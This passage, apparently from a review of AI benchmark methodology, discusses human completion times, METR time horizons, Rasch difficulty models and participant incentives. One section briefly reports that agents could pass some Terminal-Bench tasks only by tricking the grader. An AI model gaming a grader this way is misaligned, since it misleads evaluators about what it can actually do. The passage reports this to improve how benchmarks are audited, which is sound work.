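| A missing file | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | Yes |
| Weights in a statistical routine | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | No, it needed changes |
| Part of the divided problem | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | Yes |
| Comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | Yes |

The paper summarises this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The low end comes from the one fix that wasn't good enough to accept, and finishing it properly would have taken longer. For the three acceptable fixes, contractors took 14 to 19 times as long. The sample is only four problems from one project, but the ratios are so large that their exact values hardly matter.

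The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Maintainers added the comments in five minutes, and a model with a horizon of 39 minutes should nearly always succeed at a five-minute task. But GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed in about 30 runs between them. These failures are much less surprising for a task that took contractors over an hour and a half.

Contractors had trouble because they often didn't know the project's tools, while models knew the tools but coped badly with a large, unfamiliar codebase. If the ratios held for other tasks, o1's horizon of 39 minutes would correspond to 2 to 8 minutes of a maintainer's work. An employer who assumes that time horizons are based on experienced staff could therefore overestimate what a model can do by a factor of ten or more. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer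 could do in two hours.

Unfamiliarity also affects completion times on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Two tasks rated at ten minutes could therefore involve very different amounts of actual work. This may be one reason Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes.

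### Quick computer tasks that are hard for agents

METR's tasks need only text commands and code. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests agents on 108 jobs that involve operating a computer through its screen, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across emails and bank records. Two annotators estimated how long each job would take a skilled user, and the median was about 1.6 hours.

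In this benchmark, a job counted as hard for agents if five models averaged less than 30% of the available points, and easy if they averaged more than 70%. Of the jobs that take people more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of those that take between 30 minutes and two hours, and 44.4% of those that take less than 30 minutes. Only 11.1% of these shortest jobs were easy for agents.

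Tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents, but many quick tasks are hard for agents too. In one booking task, an advertisement keeps moving around the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent looks at a screenshot and decides where to click, and by then the button has moved. The task takes people little time because they can easily follow a moving target, which these agents do badly.

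The result for quick jobs rests on very few cases. If the makers classified all 108 jobs, only a split of 38 long, 61 medium and 9 quick jobs fits the three percentages. The 44.4% would then be four of the nine quick jobs, with a Wilson interval from 19% to 73%. The makers acknowledge that the cut-offs of 30% and 70% are arbitrary.

Human completion time appears to matter more when only fully completed jobs count. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the jobs that take people less than 45 minutes. None of the models compared completed more than 10% of the jobs that take 137 to 163 minutes, or any longer job. Longer jobs have more steps, and one uncorrected mistake is enough to fail a job. Partial credit makes this effect harder to see because an agent can earn many points before its first mistake.

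The makers conclude that trends in time horizons on software tasks apply only partly to general computer use. METR's own work supports this. One of its researchers reports that models' horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but their horizons in visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. A model with a two-hour horizon in software might then have one of one to three minutes in visual computer use.

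Length doesn't account for all the difficulty of software tasks either. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources, irreversible mistakes and surroundings that change during the task. Each additional feature lowered models' success rate by about eight percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. The researchers chose features they expected models to struggle with, which may exaggerate the effect.

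### Timed search and coding questions

Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to web search in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*. Their benchmark, HST-BENCH, has 753 search and coding tasks, most of them from existing benchmarks such as GAIA and *Humanity's Last Exam* or from the programming site LeetCode. Three expert annotators timed the tasks, and the researchers sorted them by average time into five groups, with upper limits of 6 seconds, 30 seconds, 2.5 minutes, 12.5 minutes and 60 minutes.

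The annotators' times agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. High agreement is easier to reach when the times range very widely, because three people may differ by a factor of two on every task and still agree that a 40-minute question takes longer than a 10-second one.

The researchers tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. All four scored lower on tasks that took people longer, and the differences between their scores were larger on those tasks. The table shows the smallest model's pass@1 as a share of the largest model's.

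| Type of task | Up to 6 seconds | 12.5 to 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 87% | 25% |
| Coding | 92% | 17% |

Someone who tested only the quick tasks would conclude that the small model is nearly as good as the large one, which is badly wrong for the long tasks. A single average over all 753 tasks would also hide the gap on long tasks. Sorting tasks by human completion time is useful even if the times are only roughly right.

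But tasks in different groups differ in more than length. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions to fill the quick end of the coding set, and a model can get some of those right by guessing. Six seconds leaves hardly any time to search the web, so the quickest search questions probably test what people and models already know. Part of the fall in scores between the quickest and the longest groups may therefore come from the change in the type of question. Comparing quick and slow questions from the same source would help separate the effect of question type from that of length.

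HST-BENCH stops at 60 minutes, and going much further would be difficult for search questions like those in BrowseComp. In the EvoBrowseComp study, people succeeded in 22% of their two-hour attempts. At that rate, one attempt per question would leave 78% of the questions without a successful time. Ten attempts per question would still leave about 8% without one (0.78^10), and more in practice because some questions are harder than average. Ten attempts at each of 100 questions could take up to 2,000 hours, not much less than METR spent on its whole collection.

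When most people fail a question, its completion times come only from those who happened to find a good route early. If one person solves a question in 20 minutes and nine others search for two hours without success, the question would have a rating of 20 minutes. Completion times work best for tasks that most qualified people eventually finish. When most people fail, the solve rate under a stated time limit is more informative.

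### METR's series since May 2026

METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even its expanded task collection, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solve almost everything in it. Because these models fail so few tasks, the fitted curve depends heavily on a handful of long ones. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in the fitting procedure had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' horizons by less. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

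On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. They doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

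Timing three attempts at each of 30 tasks of this length, at 40 hours per attempt, would take 3,600 hours, more than all the human work behind the original paper. Long tasks therefore tend to have estimated times, and the SWE-bench Verified comparison shows that an estimate can be wrong by a factor of eight when it assumes a different kind of worker.

Some of the new tasks have no natural completion time. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. A person could spend a day or a month designing an evaluation, and the time alone wouldn't show whether it was any good.

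## Difficulty estimated from model results

Few benchmark makers can afford to time people on every task, but most have many model results. When many models have attempted the same tasks, their successes and failures show which tasks are harder, at least for models. Researchers estimate how hard each task is with item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing that places test takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale.

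### The Rasch model

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability θ equals the task's difficulty b. The odds of success are e^(θ − b), so each extra unit of difficulty divides them by about 2.7.

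Suppose, with invented numbers, that models A and B each attempt three tasks 20 times.

| Task | A's successes | B's successes | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 15 | −1.65 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 | −0.55 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 1.65 |

On task 1, A's odds of success are 9 to 1 and B's are 3 to 1. A's odds are also three times B's on the other two tasks, so their abilities differ by ln 3, or 1.10. The formula depends only on differences, so researchers have to choose a zero point. If the two abilities average zero, A's is 0.55 and B's is −0.55. B has even odds on task 2, so that task's difficulty is also −0.55. B's odds are three times as high on task 1 as on task 2, which makes task 1 easier by 1.10. On task 3 they are one-ninth of what they are on task 2, so task 3 is harder than task 2 by 2.20.

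Real results never fit this neatly, and software looks for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most likely.

The scale is most useful when different models have attempted different tasks. If only B had attempted task 1 and only A had attempted task 2, both tasks would have a solve rate of 75% and look equally hard. But if we knew from other tasks that A was the stronger model, we could infer that task 2 is harder.

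METR's time-horizon formula has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon as ability and the logarithm of human time as difficulty. METR sets each task's difficulty in advance by timing people, whereas the Rasch model estimates it from the results. METR's formula also gives each AI its own slope, while the Rasch model uses one slope for all AIs. When METR compared alternatives, a single slope best predicted results on unseen families of tasks.

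### Sixty-six tasks above the strongest agent

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Rasch model to the results of 11 agents on 250 security tasks. In each task, an agent receives a real open-source program into which the researchers have inserted vulnerabilities. The agent must find and repair them without breaking the program, and the instructions don't name the weakness or its location. Each agent attempted every task four times, with an hour per attempt.

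Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with a pass@1 of 67.1%. The fitted model puts 66 tasks above Claude's ability, meaning that its predicted chance of solving each one is below 50%. Refitting the model to resampled data gave a 95% interval of 48 to 78 for the number of such tasks. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 77% for the four leading agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the other five.

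Agents can solve tasks whose estimated difficulty is above the strongest agent's estimated ability. Agents solved 230 of the 250 tasks at least once. Even if all 20 unsolved tasks are among the 66 above that ability, agents solved the other 46.

Because every agent made the same number of attempts at every task, the fitted abilities rank the agents in the same order as pass@1. The Rasch model mainly adds a difficulty estimate for each task on the same scale as the agents' abilities, but these estimates reflect anything that makes agents fail. For example, if a provider's safety filter blocks a request, the attempt counts as a failure, so a task can appear difficult because it resembles an attack. The benchmark has no human study, so the scale doesn't show how hard the tasks would be for a security engineer.

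A single difficulty per task also hides differences between agents. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Each agent had four attempts per task, so some of this difference is luck. But if one agent nearly always solves a task and an equally able one never does, no single number can describe how hard the task is for both.

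### Converting difficulty into human time

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, used model results to predict how long tasks take people. They combined results from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, and gave each task a second number, its discrimination a:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Discrimination measures how sharply a task separates stronger models from weaker ones. It is about 3.9 for METR's tasks and 1.1 for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. A model whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty would have a 98% chance of success on a METR task and a 75% chance on a GDPval task.

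Liu and colleagues then compared the difficulty of each of METR's 170 original tasks with the time it took people. A straight line explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each additional unit of difficulty multiplied the time by 2.26. If one task takes people ten minutes, a task two units harder should take about 51 minutes (10 × 2.26²). The same line predicts the human time for a task from any other benchmark, given its difficulty.

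The researchers tested these predictions on Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions. For 92.3% of the challenges, the predicted time was between half and twice the recorded human time. By comparison, METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts at its own tasks are within about a factor of three of the task's true length. With that much variation, a single timing would be within a factor of two about 63% of the time, and the geometric mean of four people's timings about 92% of the time, so BRIDGE did about as well on this measure as timing four people.

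However, the test was easier than it looks. Liu and colleagues left out the challenges that no model had solved, because difficulty estimates for those are unreliable. The predictions explained only 45% of the variation in human times. If both figures refer to logarithms of time, the remaining challenges must have had fairly similar human times, and guessing the same typical time for every challenge would then have been within a factor of two for about 80% of them. The human times also come from the first person or team to solve each challenge in a competition, who were probably faster than a typical skilled person.

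On SWE-bench Verified, BRIDGE matched the annotators' time categories better than both a method based on average success rates and direct guesses by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Most of its predictions are between one minute and one hour, with the most common around 4 to 15 minutes. But on four of the quickest problems, METR's contractors mostly took much longer than the annotators had expected. BRIDGE's scale comes from METR's human times, so it should predict the contractors' times. Its agreement with the annotators is therefore weaker evidence of its accuracy than it first seems.

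BRIDGE's prediction for GDPval looks doubtful. It estimates that GDPval tasks most often take 4 to 15 minutes, which seems very short for tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed to reflect their real work. Gemini 3 Pro graded the models' work without seeing experts' answers. If it was too lenient, it overstated the models' success rates, which would lower the tasks' estimated difficulty and predicted human time.

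The benchmarks also have few models in common. Six models in the data attempted both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified, and only one of them, GPT-4o, also attempted Cybench. No model attempted both METR's tasks and GDPval, so comparing those two depends on models that connect them through other benchmarks. Removing 70% of the results at random barely changed the order of task difficulties (a rank correlation of 0.94). But this test doesn't show what would happen if one of the connecting models did unusually well or badly on a benchmark because of its harness.

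BRIDGE's estimate that time horizons double about every six months is close to METR's original estimate of seven months. This supports the trend, but the two estimates share METR's human times and some of its model results.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

BRIDGE assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's expanded collection, using 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They fitted one flexible curve for all the AIs, which allowed difficulty to level off but not fall as human time increased.

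The curve was close to a straight line for most task lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used, the curve predicted results on unseen task families better than the straight line did.

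This mostly changes the estimates for GPT-4-era models, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. Today's leading models are well past the flat stretch. But the longest tasks take only about 30 hours, so the data can't rule out another flat stretch beyond that.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated runs are less informative than they seem. In 83% of the sets of runs by one AI on one task, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A few runs by another model are therefore likely to improve an estimate of a task's difficulty more than extra runs by the same model.

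They then plotted the AIs' abilities without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's published time horizons (R² = 0.996). Someone could therefore follow the progress of models without the conversion, but would still need it to say that a model can do two-hour tasks. The flat stretch shows that the conversion is less reliable at some task lengths than at others.

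### Agreement outside METR's tasks

METR's tasks range from a few seconds to more than a day, which makes a strong relationship between difficulty and human time easier to find. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) repeated the BRIDGE calibration on 1,676 tasks with human times. The rank correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.42. The average error was 0.86 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 2.4 if the logarithms were natural. Nguyen and Fithian mention two other studies, one of video understanding and one of a broad range of work tasks, in which human time predicted AI success poorly.

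People and agents can differ in which tasks they complete, even when the same tasks tend to take both more effort. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) compared them on 84 tasks in text-based computer programs. On five tasks, agents had a high completion rate and people a low one, and on six the reverse was true. But tasks that took people longer also tended to take agents more reasoning tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.62 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.75). Effort may therefore be a better guide to shared difficulty than success or failure alone.

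Studies of exam questions have found weaker agreement. In *RIDE* (2025), the difficulty of mathematics problems estimated from 35 models' answers had a rank correlation of 0.34 with human ratings. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models agreed with one another much more than with people, and that larger models were no better at predicting which questions students would find hard. Difficulty based on the models' correct answers matched human difficulty even less than the models' explicit estimates did. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study of 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national test, in which ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty.

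These questions don't require acting over many steps, so the correlations may not carry over to agentic benchmarks. But the correlations suggest a general problem: if models share the same strengths and weaknesses, testing more of them gives a more precise estimate of difficulty for models without bringing it closer to difficulty for people.

### Predicting difficulty before any agent runs

Running agents is also expensive. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent Psychometrics* that a single agent's run through SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average. They tried to predict the difficulty of coding tasks from the tasks themselves.

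The researchers first estimated the Rasch difficulty of tasks that agents had already attempted. A language model then rated features of each task, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs and how easily a solver can check the result. They also used embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Finally, they fitted a formula that predicts difficulty from these features and applied it to new tasks.

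Prediction accuracy was measured with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1.

| Basis for the prediction | New tasks from SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, with no results from it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success of each agent or model | 0.718 | 0.571 |
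| Best set of task features | 0.841 | 0.696 |
| Rasch model fitted to the actual results | 0.945 | 0.913 |

The features clearly help, but they work much less well on a new benchmark and depend on material that a person may have to write first. On SWE-bench Verified, language-model ratings reached 0.786 when based only on the problem statement and 0.845 when the rating model also saw the code, tests and reference solution.

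Krsteski and Meyer argue that AUC makes such predictions look better than they are. Using results from 17 agentic benchmarks, they gave every task the same difficulty and still obtained an AUC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806. Neither method ranks tasks within a benchmark by difficulty, which a benchmark maker needs to do when choosing among draft tasks.

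Their own predictor does somewhat better. Within benchmarks, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.399 with difficulties fitted to agents' results, falling to 0.225 on benchmarks that were not in its training data. In a closely related test, it picked the harder of two tasks 68% of the time on benchmarks in its training data and 60% of the time on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

Entropy, which measures how uncertain a language model is about each next token, was the most useful single type of feature. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its reasoning about a task, and a small open model then processed that text. Passages where the small model was uncertain were a sign that the task was difficult. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that their method uses about 4% of the tokens needed to run an agent ten times on each task.

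Predictions of difficulty can also fail within a single benchmark. *Timeline-Bench* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to human votes on agents' video editing. On 54 of its 56 tasks, even the best agent had less than a 50% chance of a win or tie. The collection a task came from explained half of the variation in difficulty, but within a collection, no description of the task or the skills it required predicted how hard it was.

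At this level of accuracy, benchmark makers can use the predictions to decide which drafts to test first, but not to set a target such as a 30% solve rate.

### Tasks that every model fails

Suppose models A and B in the earlier example attempt a fourth task 20 times each and never solve it. A difficulty of 6 fits these results better than 4, and 10 fits better still, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. Software usually avoids this by assuming that extreme difficulties are rare, but the estimate then depends heavily on that assumption. The results also can't show whether the task is very hard or broken.

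In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined 639 tasks from the development of Terminal-Bench 3, including 125 that no agent had solved honestly. For those 125, they checked whether the task author's reference solution passed, what had caused the failures, and whether agents could pass by tricking the grader.

| What the evidence showed | Tasks |
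|---|---|
| The reference solution worked and the checks found no serious fault | 78 |
| The reference solution failed | 14 |
| Infrastructure problems caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Agents could pass only by tricking the grader | 4 |
| There was too little evidence that the task was solvable | 21 |

Tasks could score zero for very different reasons. On one, all 18 attempts ended in infrastructure failures before the agents had done any real work. On another, which had a working reference solution, agents failed 33 times and produced a median of about 275,000 output tokens per failed attempt.

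Only the 78 tasks in the top row are good candidates for truly hard tasks, and for 53 of these the researchers had just one recorded run of the reference solution. Even then, the instructions may leave out something essential, because the author knew what the grader would check. Such an omission is unlikely if a person completes the task from the same instructions, but if people fail too, an expert still has to inspect the task.

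AI can do much of this inspection. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, identifying 200 as broken. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, identified 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

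Not all broken tasks appear difficult. The best model on SWE-bench Pro scores 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have weak tests that accept incomplete solutions. A Rasch model would underestimate the difficulty of these tasks, and checking only the tasks that every model fails would miss them.

Krsteski and Meyer suggest finding flawed tasks by looking for large differences between predicted and observed difficulty. They tried this on two SWE-bench Verified tasks from an audit that OpenAI described in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). One task's prompt left out necessary information, and agents found the task 1.41 standard deviations harder than predicted. The other task showed signs that models had already seen the solution, and agents found it 0.56 standard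 deviations easier than predicted. Both differences are in the expected direction, but two known cases are too few to estimate how many sound tasks the method would flag by mistake.

### How many people a benchmark maker still needs

Model results can reduce the amount of human timing needed for tasks similar to those that people have already timed. Suppose a benchmark maker has 200 new software tasks that take about an hour each. The maker could run a range of models, estimate the tasks' difficulties from the results, and time people on only 30 tasks spread across the scale. This would take about 30 hours of human work instead of 200. If the predicted time for a single task is typically off by a factor of three, the average error over 30 tasks would still be known to within a factor of about 1.5, which is precise enough to detect whether the whole scale is off by a factor of two.

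The sample should include some tasks that every model failed, because model results are least informative for those tasks. It should also cover each type of task, since a calibration based on coding could be badly wrong for computer use. *OSWORLD 2.0* found that many computer-use jobs that are quick for people are hard for agents.

Web-search questions are a poor fit for this approach because models may answer from memory and few human attempts produce a completion time to calibrate against. The estimated difficulty can also fall as new models learn more of the answers, even though the questions stay just as hard for people.

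A benchmark maker who wants to claim that a model does better than people under a two-hour limit still needs people to attempt the tasks, because even a good prediction of how long the tasks take people doesn't show how often people solve them within that limit.

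## How hard participants try, and who they are

A person who fails a question after two hours may have searched hard the whole time or lost interest after 40 minutes. They may also lack a skill the question requires. Each case counts as a failure, so boredom, poor pay and inexperience can all make a question look harder than it is.

Lost effort works like a shorter time limit. If a participant actively searches for only a share s of the time limit b, their chance of success is F(sb) instead of F(b). The ordinary participant in the earlier example, who needs a median of 100 minutes for a type of task, has a 57% chance of success with two hours of steady work. If they are distracted for one of those hours, the chance falls to 30%. Extra effort doesn't always make up for missing skill, because someone who has never heard of a specialist archive may not find the answer in it however long they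 search.

### A month of failed searches

Each of EvoBrowseComp's six evaluators attempted 100 questions and spent about 156 hours on the ones they failed. Wang and colleagues mention no pay or other reward. On a failed question, the recorded result would be the same whether the evaluator kept searching through the second hour or stopped after the first.

If Wang and colleagues recorded the order of the attempts, they could check for fatigue. Suppose the chance of success fell steadily from 30% on the first question to 14% on the hundredth, which gives the observed average of 22%. The evaluators would then have solved about 28% of their first 20 questions and 16% of their last 20. With 120 attempts in each group, that gap would be about two and a half standard errors, large enough to notice. Evaluators who stayed fresh would have solved 30%, so the published rate would be eight percentage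 points too low.

### Bonuses for success and speed

METR's participants were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. On most of the longer tasks, METR paid them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other participants. It also recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could look for cheating.

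A success bonus encourages people to continue only while success seems likely. With a hypothetical $200 bonus, a participant who is stuck and sees a 10% chance of solving the task in four more hours can expect to earn $5 an hour in bonuses by continuing. Switching to a new task with a 60% chance of success in three hours would raise that to $40 an hour. METR reports that its scheme had this effect. This helps researchers collect many successful completion times, but it lowers the success rate.

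The bonus for speed probably shortens the recorded times too, since few employees compete with their colleagues to finish first. Skill also affects the times. In the 50 recordings that METR reviewed, people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves how to do things like set up port forwarding (redirecting network traffic), so someone who did this every week would have finished sooner.

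### Testing people before they start

The question writers for *LiveBrowseComp* first had to pass a test by solving at least two of ten BrowseComp questions. If the ten questions are equally hard for an applicant, the chance of passing depends on their solve rate as follows:

| Applicant's solve rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 30% | 85% |

The test rejects most weak searchers and passes most good ones, but it also selects for patience. Applicants must spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, so one who solves exactly two questions must spend at least 16 hours on the other eight. At the $9.60 an hour that LiveBrowseComp's annotators earned, those 16 hours would cost about $154 per applicant.

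A test like this changes the reported human solve rate. Suppose half the applicants solve 10% of questions and half solve 30%, for an average of 20%. If three quarters of those who pass come from the stronger half, their average is 25%. LiveBrowseComp doesn't mention a screening test for the participants in its human comparison. Benchmark makers who screen participants should report the share who passed, so readers can tell whether the result describes ordinary people or a selected few.

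### "BE FAST"

Alazraki and colleagues wanted the best time a person could achieve on each HST-BENCH task, and their instructions included "BE FAST" in capitals. The annotators were paid graduates in computer science or related fields. They timed themselves, starting a stopwatch after reading the question slowly and stopping it as soon as they had found the answer. They put the question and search engine side by side beforehand, and they were allowed to answer from memory. In the example given to them, it takes 17 seconds to establish whether *Titanic* or *Clueless* came out first.

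These rules remove much of the delay unrelated to the task. METR's times for longer tasks include reading the instructions, so a five-minute task in HST-BENCH may involve more work than a five-minute task in METR's collection. But participants run the stopwatch themselves and can easily misuse it, for example by forgetting to stop it when they take a break.

Alazraki and colleagues discarded the times of wrong answers, then collected more attempts until each newly timed task had at least three correct answers. They also discarded times more than two standard deviations from the task's average. If they calculated the standard deviation from the same times, this rule could not have removed anything from a task with fewer than six times, because no value in a group of n can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the group's average. That limit is only 1.15 for three values. With times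 of 5, 6 and 60 minutes, for example, the 60 would stay and raise the average to almost 24 minutes. The median would be 6 minutes, which is closer to a typical time.

### Office workers ranked by quality and speed

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, combined a quality check with competition for pay. Their benchmark, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, has 100 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and presentations. They hired 20 junior workers after interviews and sample tasks, and measured the human time for each task as follows:

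1. Two randomly chosen workers do the task without AI, and the researchers record how long each takes.
2. A senior expert checks each file. If it isn't good enough, the worker revises it until it passes, and the extra time counts.
3. Each worker receives points for quality and speed.
4. If the slower worker took more than 1.3 times as long as the faster one, a third worker does the task.
5. The human time is the average of the two shortest times.

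The first two workers receive points according to this table:

| Files that needed revision | Difference in time | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Up to 1.3 times | 1.5 each |
| Neither | More than 1.3 times | 2 for the faster worker, 1 for the slower |
| One | Any | 0 for the worker who revised, 1.5 for the other |
| Both | Any | 0 each |

A third worker whose work needs no revision gets 2 points for taking less than 70% of the shorter of the two original times, 1 point for taking more than 130% of the longer, and 1.5 points otherwise. Among workers who meet the quality requirements, the top quarter each day earn 1.5 times the basic daily salary and the next quarter earn 1.25 times.

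Suppose the first two workers take 90 and 150 minutes, a difference large enough to bring in a third. If the third takes 100 minutes, the human time is the average of the two fastest times, 90 and 100, which is 95 minutes instead of 120. If the third takes 60 minutes, the human time falls to 75, and if they take 200, it stays at 120. A third attempt can therefore shorten the human time but never lengthen it, so the method tends to underestimate how long typical workers need.

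A third worker attempts the task only if the first two workers' times differ. If two people quickly hand in files with the same mistake and the expert misses it, nobody else attempts the task. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the expert couldn't check every detail, and the scores suggest that many mistakes were missed. The benchmark's software checked that the files were usable, then scored them on an average of 20 detailed criteria per task. The best human file for each task scored 27.8 out of 100 on average, and 29% of these files scored zero.

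The workers earned more by passing the expert's check quickly, not by meeting the detailed criteria. They would probably have scored higher if Zhou and colleagues had paid them according to their final scores, which would widen their lead over the best model, GLM-5.2, which scored 17.9. But the human score uses the best of two or three files for each task, so it is higher than a single worker would typically achieve.

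### Whether pay improves results

Randomised experiments show that pay improves performance in some settings but not in others. Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Success in Education*, gave a 25-minute mathematics test to high-school students in the United States and Shanghai. Just before the test, the researchers offered some students money and told them they would lose part of it for every wrong or missing answer. This left no time to study, so any improvement had to come from trying harder. American students' scores rose substantially, partly because they attempted more of the later questions. Scores in Shanghai didn't change, perhaps because the students there were already trying hard.

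How much participants are paid may matter less than what they are paid for. Mason and Watts found in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009) that paying online workers more led them to complete more tasks, but no more accurately. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) that bonuses for good work improved quality only on tasks where extra effort produces better work, and only when the bonuses were large enough for workers to notice.

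Difficult search questions are probably tasks of this kind, since many take a long time and a participant who stops early will miss the answer. But these experiments used much shorter tasks, so they can't show how much a bonus would raise the solve rate in a two-hour search. A benchmark maker could measure this by offering a bonus on a random half of the attempts. If Wang and colleagues had done so with EvoBrowseComp's 600 attempts, they would have had about an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the solve rate from 22% to 32%, without any extra hours.

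### Participants who secretly use AI

A participant who wants a bonus can also ask a language model for the answer. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and an AI-text detector that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up that year, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, about 30% of workers used one when the instructions didn't mention AI. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

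These were anonymous workers on a writing task, and professionals who know the researchers may cheat less. But models are far more capable now than in 2023, so the temptation is greater. Suppose a study reports a human solve rate of 22%, but participants secretly used a model with a 42% solve rate on 15% of the attempts. The rate without AI would then be (22 − 0.15 × 42) / 0.85, or about 18%. Hidden AI use raises the measured human solve rate, and the same study can also have bored participants, who lower it.

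METR excluded attempts in which participants had used forbidden AI tools. Its recordings help detect this, although they wouldn't show someone using a phone off-screen. A rule that bans only "AI assistants" can also be unclear, because participants have to decide whether it covers the AI-generated summary at the top of a page of search results. Alazraki and colleagues banned chatbots but let annotators read these summaries.

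### The dispute over METR's participants

METR considers its participants' time horizon of about 1.5 hours too low to compare directly with models' horizons, mainly because of how it paid people.

A post on the online forum LessWrong proposes using the human results despite their weakness, because its author considers them a better standard than METR's fixed targets of 50% and 80% success. Nobody has shown that people reach those targets on long tasks. METR's fitted curve for people predicts a success rate of about 22% on 16-hour tasks, so a model could fall well short of 50% and still do better than METR's participants.

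The author instead looks for the task length at which a model's success curve crosses the human one. For a task of d minutes, METR's curves are equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β log₂ d))),

where α sets the height of the curve and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model and people have the same chance of success when

d = 2^((α_people − α_model) / (β_model − β_people)).

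For GPT-5, this is 269 minutes, compared with a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. The model was more reliable than METR's participants on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones.

The result depends heavily on how well people do on long tasks. The author recalculated it assuming that better incentives would raise human success on 16-hour tasks from 22% to 50%.

| Model | With METR's human record | With the higher human success rate |
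|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 440 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 444 billion minutes | 36 minutes |

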